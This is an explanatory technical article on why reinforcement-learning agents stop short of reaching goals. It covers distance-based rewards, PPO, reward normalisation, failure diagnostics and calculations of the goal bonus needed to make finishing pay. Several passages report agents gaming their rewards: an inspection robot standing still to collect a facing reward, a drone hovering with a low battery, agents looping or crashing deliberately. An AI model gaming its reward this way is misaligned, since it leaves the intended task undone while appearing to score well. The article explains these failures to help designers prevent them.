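# Why reinforcement-learning agents stop short of the goal: distance-based rewards and reward normalisation

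## Rewards, returns and the ways an agent can stop short

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, the reward, from a formula that a designer has written to reflect the task. In many tasks the agent has to reach something, as when a robot arm moves its fingertip to a target, a wheeled robot drives to a doorway, or a simulated ant crosses a maze. In these tasks agents often learn to approach the goal but never reach it. They circle a short distance away, press against a wall, or wander. A stall is a learned behaviour that stops improving before the task is complete, and hovering is a stall close to the goal.

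When an agent stops short of the goal, practitioners tend to blame either the reward or its normalisation. The reward may increase smoothly as the agent gets closer but include no bonus for arriving. Normalisation, which rescales rewards during training, may have made the signal too small to learn from. Both explanations are plausible, but some agents stop short for other reasons.

### A corridor and a sum of rewards

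Most of the arithmetic can be illustrated with an agent in a straight corridor, starting 10 m from the goal. At each step it can move 0.1 m towards the goal, move 0.1 m away, or stand still. The task counts as done once the agent is within 0.2 m of the goal, a distance called the success radius. This value is realistic. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which is about robots escaping tight dead ends, uses the same one. An agent that walks straight ahead arrives after 98 steps.

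One attempt, from the start to whatever ends it, is an episode. The agent's learned rule for choosing actions is its policy, usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of an episode's rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number below 1, and in the corridor it is 0.99. A reward of 1 on arrival at step 98 therefore adds 0.99⁹⁷, or about 0.38, to the return from the start. The same reward 500 steps away adds less than 0.01. As a rule of thumb, discounting drops rewards much more than 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) gives this rule in terms of the effects of an action. For γ = 0.99 that is 100 steps, so at the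 start of the corridor the goal is right at the edge of what the agent takes into account.

### Arriving and running out of time

An episode can end because the agent reached the goal or failed, for example by crashing, or because time ran out. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes the widely used software library of that name, calls the first kind of ending termination and the second truncation. After termination there are no more rewards, so the value of future rewards is 0. After truncation the agent could have kept collecting rewards, and the learning algorithm should estimate them. In the paper's example of a race, a car that is about to crash just past the finish line loses nothing if crossing the line terminates the episode. If a time limit truncates the episode instead, the agent learns to drive as though the race continues.

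Code that treats a time-out as a real ending gives the agent a misleading training signal. Suppose the agent expects a future return of 0.5 from its current state when the time limit ends the episode. The code replaces that 0.5 with 0, which makes the last action look worse than it was. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends adding the estimated future value at time-outs when the policy is meant to work beyond the limit. It also argues for telling the agent how much time remains, which makes sense when the deadline is part of the task.

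### How PPO makes some actions more likely

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It is a policy-gradient method, meaning that it adjusts the policy's parameters directly in whatever direction raises the expected return. Each round goes like this:

1. Run the current policy for a fixed number of steps and record the states, actions and rewards.
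2. For every action taken, estimate its advantage: how much better it turned out than the agent's own estimate for that state.
3. Adjust the network, over several passes through the data, so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
4. Collect fresh data with the new policy.

The estimates in the second step need a value function V, a second learned quantity that predicts the return from any state. The simplest estimate of an advantage looks one step ahead:

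advantage ≈ r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s is the state before the action and s′ the state after it. Suppose the only reward is for arriving, and halfway down the corridor V(s) is 0.50. A step forward earns nothing yet but leads to a place worth 0.52, so its advantage is 0.99 × 0.52 − 0.50, about +0.015. A step back, to a place worth 0.48, comes out at −0.025. The probability of stepping forward goes up although no reward has arrived. In practice implementations blend this one-step estimate with estimates over longer stretches.

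The subtraction matters a great deal for stalling because PPO learns from the difference between what happened and what the agent expected. If a large reward comes whatever the agent does, V soon includes it and the subtraction cancels it, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another.

PPO also limits how far one round can move the policy. It divides each action's new probability by its old one and removes any gain from pushing this ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, raising a good action's probability from 0.50 brings no further gain once it reaches 0.60. The original PPO paper reports an average score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1.

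The full objective can contain two more terms. When the policy and the value function share a network, one term penalises errors in V. The other is an entropy bonus, which favours more random policies so that the agent keeps exploring.

### Rewards made from distance

The most direct reward for a reaching task is a sparse reward, which the agent receives only on completion. In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) define it as 1 if d ≤ δ and 0 otherwise, where d is the distance to the goal after a step and δ is the success radius. This reward matches the task exactly, but an untrained agent almost never receives it. If the corridor is closed behind the starting point, an agent that steps forwards and backwards at random needs nearly 10,000 steps on average to reach the goal for the first time. Until then, every reward is 0 and so is every difference between rewards.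 *Stepping Out of the Shadows* (2024) attributes the difficulty of its own obstacle-avoidance task to this lack of any signal for the initial random behaviour, and also tries a reward for moving closer.

Theory suggests that the small size of the rewarded region slows learning more than the delay before the reward. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) solves a simplified model in which an agent picks a series of velocities and earns a reward that falls off steeply around a target. Learning is fast when the agent's first attempts end close to the target, but learning time grows exponentially with distance. By the paper's formula, an agent whose first attempts end six target-widths away needs close to nine thousand times as long as one whose first attempts end four away. Dividing the journey into more steps made almost no difference.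 The agent in this model cannot react during an episode, so the numbers do not carry over to a maze, but the model does explain the appeal of a reward with a slope that the agent can detect from anywhere.

Designers use distance to supply such a slope in two main ways. A closeness reward depends on the current distance at every step, while a progress reward depends on the change in distance since the last step. Designers can add a goal bonus B to either, given once on completion. For an agent that walks straight to the goal in the corridor, the rewards are as follows.

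| Reward | Formula at step t | Step 1 (9.9 m left) | Step 97 (0.3 m left) | Step 98 (arrival) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 1 if dₜ ≤ δ, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Closeness | −dₜ | −9.9 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Progress | dₜ₋₁ − dₜ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Goal bonus | B if dₜ ≤ δ, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

Some closeness rewards are positive and shrink with distance d, such as exp(−d/σ), where σ sets the rate. Potential-based shaping is a variant of the progress reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. Distance can be measured in a straight line or as geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path around obstacles. *Think before Go* (2026), on robots that look for the spot where a photograph was taken, describes a reward that combines geodesic progress, a small penalty per step and a bonus for success.

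Real tasks often mix all of these. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm with PPO to reach a point behind two pillars. The agent received −d and a fixed penalty at each step, and a one-time bonus on arrival. A further term rewarded progress without penalising retreat, so that detours round the pillars would incur no extra penalty.

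Distance terms help early in training, but they can make the final policy worse. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared rewards on a two-jointed arm, with 30 training runs for each. The runs with a distance reward learned fastest. Those with a flat −1 per step until arrival learned more slowly and more erratically but ended with better policies.

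### Four kinds of stall

Sometimes an agent stops short because hovering brings more reward than finishing would. In *Sight Over Site* (2025), an inspection robot had to find a position from which it could see a target, and part of its reward was for facing the right way. The robot learned to stand still, face the target and keep collecting that reward, despite a penalty for running out the 100-step limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general account of the field, gives a similar example of reward hacking (exploiting a loophole in the reward instead of doing the task). A drone rewarded for coverage hovers near its users while its battery runs dangerously low.

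A loophole can also reward an agent for moving back and forth. A one-sided progress term like Hao's would do this on its own, since every forward step in the corridor earns 0.1 and the step back carries no penalty. Hao's other terms discourage this, and policies trained on the full reward reached the goal without a collision in more than 88 percent of episodes. When an agent stalls because of a loophole, the learning algorithm is working correctly. It has found a high return, and better optimisation would only make the agent hover more reliably.

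**The reward is almost flat near the goal.** The agent gains nothing by lingering, but it has little reason to take the last few steps. Whether this can happen depends on the shape of the reward. With −d, a step forward improves the reward by 0.1 anywhere in the corridor. With −d², a fairly natural alternative, the first step improves it by 1.99, but the step from 0.3 m to 0.2 m improves it by only 0.05.

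Nakshbandi, An and Du (2026), in *Sparse-TD-JEPA*, give an example using a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. Their baseline agent enters the room containing the goal, moves in and out, doubles back and runs out of time. The estimated reward stays high across most of the room, with no clear peak at the goal. This is a single episode, and the reward comes from a learned model rather than a designer's formula. A change to training that generally sharpened the estimated reward also raised success on that group of mazes from 41 to 56 percent. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the change could have improved the agent in other ways.

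**An obstacle blocks the direct line.** If the way to the goal first leads away from it, a distance reward penalises the correct first moves. The agent settles in the closest spot it can reach directly. This is a local minimum, where no small change in behaviour improves the result, although a better behaviour exists. Trott and colleagues trained PPO with a plain distance reward in a two-dimensional maze, and the agent kept going into the same corridor and did not reach the goal in any of five runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Distance Gradient* (2020) describes the same problem in an environment designed to cause it, with an area close to the goal but cut off from it.

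Distance rewards can sometimes work when there are obstacles. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) adds a closeness reward so that its robot crosses an obstacle instead of stalling in front of it. That robot can go over the obstacle, so getting closer is the same as making progress.

**The whole signal is too weak.** The reward may point the right way everywhere and still lose out to something else in training. PPO's entropy bonus is the obvious rival, since it does not shrink when the rewards do. Take one state with two actions, forward and back, and hold their advantages fixed. If c is the weight on the entropy bonus, the objective is highest when

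log(p / (1 − p)) = (advantage of forward − advantage of back) / c

where p is the probability of going forward. With c = 0.01 and a gap of 0.1 between the advantages, p is above 0.999. Divide all rewards by 100 and the gap becomes 0.001, which gives p = 0.525, little better than a coin toss. The agent in this stall may not be anywhere near the goal. How common it is depends on the set-up: the PPO paper's own comparison on simulated robots used no entropy bonus at all. A cost inside the reward can play the same part. In Vastola and Rajan's model the agent also pays for effort, and far from the target the pull towards less effort remains while the pull towards the target almost disappears.

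Running reward normalisation divides each reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of discounted returns. Other kinds of normalisation rescale the advantages within a training batch or score each attempt against other attempts at the same task. Any of these methods can enlarge a weak signal or shrink a strong one.

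## Finding out where and how the agent stops

Training curves and a few hundred recorded episodes can often narrow a stall down to one or two causes, and collecting them takes much less time than retraining. Each recording should contain the agent's position and action at every step, each reward term separately, and how the episode ended. PyTorch's checklist *Things to consider when debugging RL* recommends running the algorithm on a toy problem with a known best return. It also recommends watching the agent, since a video can reveal a bug or loophole that doesn't show in a learning curve.

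### Reading the curves and the recordings

The first sign of a stall is an average return that keeps rising while the success rate stays flat. In the corridor, with the closeness reward −d, a limit of 500 steps and no discounting, an agent that never leaves the start collects −5,000. One that walks to 0.3 m from the goal and stays there collects about −616, and one that finishes collects −495. Learning to hover therefore raises the return by 97 percent as much as learning to finish would, so a plot of return alone makes the run look almost done even though the success rate is zero.

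The next plot is a histogram of the distance to the goal at the end of each episode, because the average distance can be misleading. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?*, tested robots that search simulated homes for a given kind of object, and counted an episode as a success if it ended within 1 m of such an object. One of their systems ended 0.74 m away on average, yet it failed in more than 15 percent of episodes.

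A histogram also shows clusters. *AgenticJevNav* (2026), about a system that searches for objects and announces when it has arrived, plots the final positions of 16 failures in 60 trials. In three of them, the system announced its arrival between 1.828 and 1.830 m from the target, when the limit was 1.6 m. Distances this similar look more like a fault in the stopping rule than bad luck. It helps to record geodesic distance as well as straight-line distance, because an agent half a metre from the goal in a straight line may have to take a long route around a wall.

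The next step is to sort the failures by how they ended. A time-out could mean that the agent had stalled or that it was just slow, and running the same policy with twice the step limit will usually show which. Collisions near the goal suggest an obstacle, or steering that is too clumsy for a tight space. Some simulators block a move into a wall without ending the episode, so blocked moves need a separate count.

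To see what the agent was doing when time ran out, one can divide the floor into small cells and count how many different ones it entered during its last 100 steps. A count of 1 means it stood still, and a count of 2 means it shuttled back and forth. A dozen cells in a repeating order means it circled, while a count that keeps growing means it was still searching. Wang and colleagues used a similar counter to free stuck robots during an episode. After enough blocked moves, a fixed rule made the robot turn until it could get out. Without this rule, one system's success rate fell from 84.4 to 81.3 percent.

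The last comparison is between the random and greedy versions of the policy. The random version, which PPO uses during training, draws each action from the policy's probabilities, while the greedy version always takes the most probable action. The corridor agent that a weak signal left with a 0.525 probability of stepping forward advances 0.005 m per step on average, so it needs about 1,960 steps to cover the 9.8 m to the success radius. The greedy version steps forward every time and arrives in 98 steps. If the random version finishes and the greedy one does not, the most probable actions probably form a loop or lead into a wall, and chance moves get the agent out.

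The table shows the pattern to expect from each kind of stall. These patterns come from reasoning about how the stalls work, not from a controlled test, and a real run can mix two kinds of stall.

| Stall | Return and success | Final distances | Before time runs out | Greedy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering brings more reward than finishing | Return keeps rising and may pass that of successful episodes; success is flat or falls | Tight cluster just outside the success radius | Stands still or repeats a small loop | Hovers too, often more steadily |
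| Reward almost flat near the goal | Return levels off close to that of successful episodes; some episodes succeed | Spread over a band around the goal | Drifts and doubles back near the goal | Finishes if its slight preference is right, otherwise freezes |
| Obstacle blocks the direct line | Return levels off early; success depends on the starting point | The same few spots, near in a straight line but far on foot | Presses against a wall or paces along it | Ends at the same spots |
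| Whole signal too weak | Return hardly moves | Wide spread, often near the start | Wanders | Can do much better than the random version |

### Two stalls in the reward logs

Logging each reward term separately can show a stall clearly. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses a language model to write reward code. After a policy has trained on that reward, the system uses a vision-language model to analyse the recordings and suggest what went wrong.

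In one of their tasks, a simulated humanoid has to push a box to within 0.1 m of a target spot. In the recorded episode, it pushed the box most of the way and then stayed in a crouch, pressed against it, until the episode ended. The reward term for closeness reached about 0.92 by step 312 and stayed there through step 499. A term for stopping near the target stayed between 0.51 and 0.57. The term for success was 0 at every step.

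This is the pattern of a reward that favours hovering, and the published reward code is consistent with this. Success gives 8 points once and ends the episode, while the other terms together can give up to 1.1 points at every step. With the discount factor of 0.98 that Lee and colleagues used, a steady 0.16 points per step adds up to a discounted total of 0.16/(1 − 0.98) = 8 points. A humanoid that collects more than 0.16 points per step while leaning on the box would therefore lose reward by finishing. However, the names in the log differ from those in the published code, so the policy may have trained on another version of the reward.

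In the other episode, a robot gripper had to plug a charger into a socket with a tolerance of 5 mm. It grasped the charger and carried it to the socket, but then hovered in front of it. The position term stayed between 0.71 and 0.73 from step 14 onwards, and the gripper never received the success bonus. The model that reviewed the episode attributed this to distance terms that flattened out near the socket, so that pushing further earned little extra reward. The revised reward included a term that rises steeply over the last centimetre. Both cases are single episodes diagnosed by a model, so they illustrate the symptoms but are weaker evidence of the causes.

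### Failures that only look like stalls

An agent can reach the goal and still fail because it has not declared its arrival. In many navigation tasks the agent must choose a stop action inside the success radius, and stopping anywhere else ends the episode as a failure. According to PyTorch's checklist, an agent may learn never to use an action that leads to failure early in training, such as "submit your work". An untrained agent that chooses evenly between moving forward, turning left, turning right and stopping has a 0.3 percent chance of getting through 20 steps without stopping. Nearly all its early stops come too soon, and if it could otherwise have gone on collecting progress rewards, each of them makes stopping less likely. The agent may then learn to walk to the goal and wait there, which on video looks just like hovering for reward.

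One can detect the problem by comparing the share of episodes in which the agent was ever inside the radius, called the oracle success rate, with the share that succeeded. *Dual-Layer Semantic-Spatial Belief Mapping for Aerial Object Goal Navigation* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an oracle success rate of 35.57 percent and an actual success rate of 21.61 percent for a simulated drone that looks for objects outdoors. The drone chose to stop in 51 percent of episodes, hit the step limit in 27.5 percent and collided in 21.5 percent. Fewer than half of its stops were in the right place, so wrong stops were slightly more common than time-outs. The drone uses a planner and a vision-language model, so its reward did not cause these failures, but the same comparison works for a trained policy.

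Researchers can also take the stopping decision away from the agent. *Learning to Map for Active Semantic Goal Navigation* (2021) describes a test that stops the agent automatically once it is close enough to the target. This improved results more than giving the agent perfect shortest paths did, which suggests that the agent often reached its target without recognising it. A milder version, in *Last-Mile Embodied Visual Navigation* (2022), lets the agent continue after a wrong stop until it has made a fixed number of them. The agent succeeded more often when this limit was higher. Neither test needs retraining.

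Failure to recognise the target can look similar but is a separate problem. In *HM3D-OVON* (2024), a benchmark in which robots look for objects named in free text, a trained agent sometimes entered the success region, left it and stopped somewhere else. This failure rose from 2.2 to 11.4 to 17.8 percent over three test sets, which the paper attributes to target objects increasingly unlike those in training. A reward problem would probably show up on familiar objects as well. A direct test is to give the agent the correct labels for everything it sees and check whether it then finishes, which would mean its perception was at fault.

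Control can also be too coarse for the success radius. Suppose each move in the corridor covers 0.5 m and the agent starts 10.25 m from the goal. It stops 0.25 m short, and its next move takes it 0.25 m past. Both positions are outside the 0.2 m success radius, so the agent moves back and forth between them until time runs out, and no change to the reward can fix this. On a straight line, a step of at most twice the success radius cannot jump over the goal region. In open space, large fixed turns can also make the agent miss to the side. A good test is to run a simple hand-written controller with the same actions. If it reaches the goal easily, the action set is fine enough.

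Sometimes the steering code and the benchmark use different distances to define arrival. In every recorded failure in *Ask to Evolve* (2026), a study of robots that can question a guide about their target, the robot had identified the right object but stopped too far away. In one example, the controller confirmed arrival 0.73 m from a bookcase, but the benchmark required the robot to be within 0.25 m. In a histogram of final distances, such failures would form a cluster outside the success radius, much like hovering, but these episodes end with a declared arrival instead of a time-out.

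### How often robots stall in object-goal navigation

People are still clearly better than trained systems at object-goal navigation, the task of finding a named kind of object in an unfamiliar building. Wang and colleagues asked five robotics researchers who had never tried the task to steer the simulated robot, using the same first-person colour and depth images and the same actions as the trained policy. After practising in the training homes, the researchers succeeded in 98.0 percent of episodes, compared with 85.3 percent for the best trained system. They played only a subset of the test episodes, which Wang and colleagues chose so that the policy did about as well on it as on the full set.

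Little of this gap seems to come from stalling near the goal. Wang and colleagues manually reviewed 1,000 test episodes and found 120 failures. In 68 of them, the software that identifies objects made an error, most often mistaking a bed for a sofa. The robot got trapped in a narrow space in 17 cases, ran out of steps before it had explored enough in 15, and went to the wrong floor in 11. Map errors caused another 2. In only 7 cases did the robot locate the target but fail to stop there, typically because an inaccurate map of a narrow space kept it from getting close. Even counting the trapped robots, at most 24 of the 120 failures could be considered stalls. In another 21 episodes, the human reviewers judged that the robot had succeeded, but the result did not meet the simulator's strict criteria.

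Agents are less likely to hover for reward in these systems than in some others, because the trained policy only chooses where to head next and other code steers the robot there. Wang and colleagues got slightly better results with a reward for exploration and progress and no success bonus (85.2 percent) than with a reward for exploration and success and a penalty per step (83.8 percent), so a missing goal bonus need not cause a stall in such a system.

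Other hand-sorted failures show a similar pattern. *PIRLNav* (2023) covers 592 failures of an agent trained first by imitating demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning. In 12 percent of them the agent kept bumping into things close to its target. In 20 percent it saw the target but did not go to it, and in 27 percent it found a correct object that the dataset had failed to label. *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectNav* (2021) distinguishes agents that get stuck near the goal from agents that see the goal, approach it and walk past. It suggests that the reward for exploration may cause the second behaviour.

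### Changing one thing at a time

The symptoms can suggest a cause, but confirming it requires a controlled change to the training. *On-policy Object Goal Navigation with Exploration Bonuses* (Maia, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Ottawa, shows how much the design of those changes matters. Maia used PPO to train agents to look for 12 kinds of object in simulated apartments. An agent had 500 steps to stop within 1 m of the object with it in view. It received a reward of 10 for success, −0.01 per step, and a progress reward based on geodesic distance.

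Maia removed parts of this set-up one after another and left each part out of most later runs. The table shows the relevant runs and their success rates in apartments the agent had not seen in training.

| Progress reward | Depth images | Advantage normalisation | Training steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 10 million | 12.33% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 10 million | 14.67% |
| No | No | Yes | 10 million | 13.83% |
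| No | No | Yes | 50 million | 19.06% |
| No | No | No | 50 million | 20.00% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 50 million | 12.11% |

The top two rows differ only in the progress reward, and average success was higher without it. Removing it raised success from 25.6 to 43.1 percent on the easiest episodes, those with the shortest paths to the target, but lowered it from 6.1 to 2.5 percent on the hardest, roughly the 40 percent with the longest paths. With the progress reward, the agent learned to find televisions and house plants and almost nothing else. Without it, the agent did worse on those two but began to find basketballs and rubbish bins. The progress reward can therefore appear to help or harm, depending on whether the test uses long or short paths.

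Removing advantage normalisation raised success from 19.06 to 20.00 percent. The reported rates imply 150 test episodes for each kind of object, or 1,800 in all, so the gain is about 17 episodes. The agent succeeded in 21 more episodes with basketballs and four fewer with the other eleven kinds of object combined. The basketball results were also unstable. In three runs that differed only in the length of training, the agent found basketballs in 22, 43 and 25 percent of episodes after 10, 20 and 50 million steps. Maia concludes that removing normalisation made little difference, and suggests that the gain may be due to variation between runs.

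The largest gap in the table is the hardest to interpret, because the two set-ups differ in the progress reward, the depth images and advantage normalisation. After 50 million steps the original set-up reached 12.11 percent and Maia's final version 20.00 percent. This is a fair test of the three changes together, but it can't show which of them was responsible. Maia also never removed advantage normalisation while keeping the progress reward, and that run is needed to test whether normalisation interferes with a distance-based reward.

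Each figure in the table comes from a single training run, which Maia attributes to the time each run took. The random seed is a number that determines the network's initial weights and the chance events in training, so the same code can produce quite different policies under different seeds. The success rate and path efficiency that Maia tracked also don't distinguish an agent that hovered at the target from one that never came near it.

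A small experiment would avoid most of these problems. It would have four versions of the agent, one for each combination of progress reward (on or off) and advantage normalisation (on or off). Each version could be compared with one that differs in only one setting, and the four together would show whether the effect of normalisation depends on the reward. Five seeds per version would make 20 runs. Maia's agents without depth images needed about 21 hours for 10 million steps, so the whole experiment would have taken a little over 17 days on the same workstation.

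## Working out whether the reward favours finishing over hovering

Before starting weeks of training runs, one can quickly calculate whether the reward favours hovering. For an agent just outside the success radius, the calculation compares the return from staying there with the return from finishing. If staying brings the higher return, the reward has to change, but if finishing does, the stall has some other cause.

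### The smallest bonus that makes finishing better

Suppose an agent earns a reward r at every step while it hovers, and N steps remain before the time limit. With discounting, hovering is worth

r + γr + γ²r + … + γ^(N−1)r = r(1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ)

Now let the agent finish with its next step, which ends the episode. It receives the goal bonus B and pays c, the cost of the last approach. This cost covers effort, penalties and the risk of a collision, minus any ordinary reward the agent earns on that step. Finishing is worth B − c, so it beats hovering when

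B > r(1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ) + c

If the final approach takes several steps, discounting slightly reduces the bonus's value at the start of the approach. With γ = 0.99, a ten-step approach raises the required bonus by about 9 percent.

Suppose an agent in the corridor hovers 0.3 m from the goal and receives the closeness reward e^(−d). It earns 0.74 per step, which adds up to about 74 if there is plenty of time left. The step that finishes the task earns an ordinary reward of 0.82, so the bonus for finishing has to be at least 73.3 to make up the difference. With a bonus of 10, finishing earns only 10.8 and hovering earns almost seven times as much, even though the closeness reward never exceeds 1 per step.

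Whether the agent does better by finishing or hovering depends heavily on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, hovering is worth 7.4, so a bonus of 10 for finishing is enough. With γ = 0.999, hovering is worth 741, and the same bonus is far too small. Raising γ to make the agent give more weight to future rewards can therefore make it hover, even if the reward function stays the same.

A tighter time limit does not remove the incentive to hover. With 15 steps left, hovering to the end is worth 10.4, slightly less than the 10.8 for finishing at once, but the agent can also hover for a while and finish later. Delaying the finish by one step earns 0.74 and loses 1 percent of 10.8, or about 0.11. Waiting therefore increases the return at every step except the last, so an agent that can observe the time left does best by hovering until the final step and then finishing. To make finishing at once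 the best choice, the bonus has to exceed r/(1 − γ) + c, the threshold for unlimited time, however short the episode is.

The final approach can also lose the agent a lot of reward while it is still unskilled. If one attempt in five ends in a crash, which carries a penalty of 10 and ends the episode, the smallest bonus that makes finishing better than hovering rises from 73 to about 94. If nine attempts in ten crash, as they might early in training, it rises to about 830. An agent may therefore learn to hover even though the bonus would be large enough for a skilled one.

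### When the closeness reward is negative

With the reward −d, an agent that hovers 0.3 m from the goal receives −0.3 per step, or about −30 in total. If arrival ends the episode, an agent that finishes receives −0.2 only once, so finishing gives a much higher return even without a bonus.

If the episode continues after arrival, the advantage is much smaller. The agent loses 0.2 per step at the edge of the success radius and 0.3 per step where it was hovering, so moving the last 0.1 m gains it only 0.1 per step. If holding the closer position adds 0.1 per step to a robot arm's effort penalty, the arm gains nothing by moving there. A 1 percent chance per step of a collision with a penalty of 10 has the same effect.

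The table compares these cases for γ = 0.99 and no time limit. It also includes e^(−d) − 1, which has the same slope as e^(−d) everywhere but is never positive.

| Reward per step | On arrival | Hovering at 0.3 m | Finishing without a bonus | Smallest sufficient bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−d) | Episode ends | 74.1 | 0.8 | 73.3 |
| e^(−d) − 1 | Episode ends | −25.9 | −0.2 | None |
| −d | Episode ends | −30 | −0.2 | None |
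| −d | Episode continues | −30 | −20, staying at 0.2 m | None, unless staying at 0.2 m costs over 0.1 more per step |

For a real agent, the value of hovering is the average total reward per step over the last 100 steps of a recorded stalled episode, divided by 1 − γ. The value of finishing is the sum of the discounted rewards that a hand-written controller receives, under the same reward code, when it starts from the same state and completes the task. Running reward normalisation does not change which value is larger as long as it divides both returns by the same number.

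The calculation can also show that the reward is not the cause of the failure. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Very simple environment with continuous action space fails to learn effectively*, a user describes training PPO to reach a target in an empty square one unit wide. The agent received −d at each step, 10 for reaching the target and −10 if it ran out of time after 500 steps. After a million training steps, it reached the target less than half the time, and otherwise got stuck in a corner or pushed against the border.

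With γ = 0.99, sitting half a unit from the target gives a return of about −50, while finishing earns 10 minus a few small distance penalties. The reward clearly favours finishing, so the problem must be elsewhere. Switching to a progress reward did not fix it. Another user kept the progress reward, cut the arrival reward to 0.2 and raised the learning rate tenfold, and the agent then seemed to improve. This suggests the training settings are at fault, but the user made both changes at once, and this is only one anecdote.

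### When any ending will do

An agent collects no rewards after an episode ends, so ending it is a loss if the remaining rewards would have been positive. If they would have been negative, ending the episode is a gain, even if the agent ends it by crashing. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these effects survival bias and termination bias, respectively.

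In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) examine both for agents that learn by imitating an expert. In the method they study, a second network compares the agent's actions with the expert's and turns the result into a reward. One common formula for this reward gives only positive numbers. They warn that the agent may then move in loops or take tiny steps near the expert's path, collecting reward without attempting the task.

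Their example has a start, a middle state and a goal. The expert goes straight through, but the agent can also step back from the middle to the start and repeat the first move. With γ = 0.99, repeating this loop gives a higher return than going to the goal unless the reward for the first move is below about 2 percent of the reward for the last one. In the example it is 63 percent, so γ would have to fall to about 0.73 before going to the goal became the better choice. Another common reward formula gives only negative rewards, so an agent trained on it has a reason to end the episode early.

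This second effect can be strong in the corridor. Suppose the agent can crash into a wall right behind the starting point, which ends the episode. With the reward −d, crashing at once gives a return of −10, while walking to the goal gives a discounted return of −366. The agent therefore does better by crashing unless the crash penalty is more than 356. A goal bonus has to be larger than a crash penalty because it comes 98 steps later, so at the start it is worth only 38 percent of its size. Without a crash penalty, the bonus would have to be more than 940.

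This problem arose in a project with a real four-legged robot. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) reports that a penalty equal to the size of the tracking error was so high early in training that falling over, which ended the episode, became the more rewarding strategy. The project replaced it with a bell-shaped function whose size before weighting never exceeds 0.25, so a large error no longer led to such a large penalty for staying upright. The paper adds that other bell-shaped functions would work as well.

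*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for reward-learning and imitation-learning algorithms, includes a quick test for both biases. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. It should keep alternating in the version where every reward is +1 and leave immediately in the version where every reward is −1. An algorithm that stays in both versions, or leaves in both, is biased towards that choice.

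### Where common distance rewards are flat

The comparison so far depends on the level of the reward, meaning how much the agent collects by staying put. Subtracting a constant from the reward at every step changes this level but not the slope, meaning how much the reward improves when the agent moves closer to the goal. A reward can therefore favour finishing and still give the agent little information about which way to move.

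The table shows how much the reward per step improves when the agent moves 0.1 m closer from four distances.

| Reward | 10 m to 9.9 m | 3 m to 2.9 m | 1 m to 0.9 m | 0.3 m to 0.2 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, −d | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Squared, −d² | 1.99 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Exponential, e^(−d) | 0.000005 | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.078 |
| Gaussian, e^(−d²) | Practically 0 | 0.0001 | 0.077 | 0.047 |

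The exponential reward is the reverse of the squared one, almost flat far from the goal and steepest at the goal. The Gaussian, a bell curve, is flat at the goal and far away from it, and steepest about 0.7 m from the goal.

No single width makes the exponential steep at both ends of the corridor. An agent can detect a wider one, such as e^(−d/3), from further away because the first step is worth 0.001 instead of 0.000005, but the last step is then worth only 0.031 instead of 0.078.

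Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024), in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, measured the effect of a reward that flattens near the target. They trained a simulated car to keep a set gap behind another car driving at constant speed. The car settled 0.27 m away from the correct gap when the penalty was the squared error, and 0.0029 m away when it was the absolute error.

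The squared penalty is lowest exactly at the correct gap, and a conventional optimiser using the same penalty reached that gap almost exactly. The learned policy stopped short because the remaining improvement was tiny. Its total cost was 9.24, which is 1.3 percent above the optimiser's 9.12. With the weights in the paper, a constant error of 0.27 m adds a penalty of about 0.0001 per step under the squared form and 0.006 under the absolute form, more than fifty times as much.

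However, the absolute penalty led to sharp peaks in the rate at which the car's acceleration changed, which passengers would feel as jerks. Wang, Zheng and Lin therefore kept the squared penalty and added a second penalty for error that accumulates over time. Two versions of this combination reduced the final error to 0.007 m and 0.009 m without the sharp peaks.

### A flat reward that nobody designed

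The four-legged robot that doubled back in the goal room of a maze had the same kind of problem, but its reward did not come from a distance formula. Nakshbandi and colleagues first train an agent on recorded movements without any rewards. An encoder network learns to describe each state with 50 numbers. To set a task, the system fits a weighted sum of those numbers to the rewards in a sample of labelled states.

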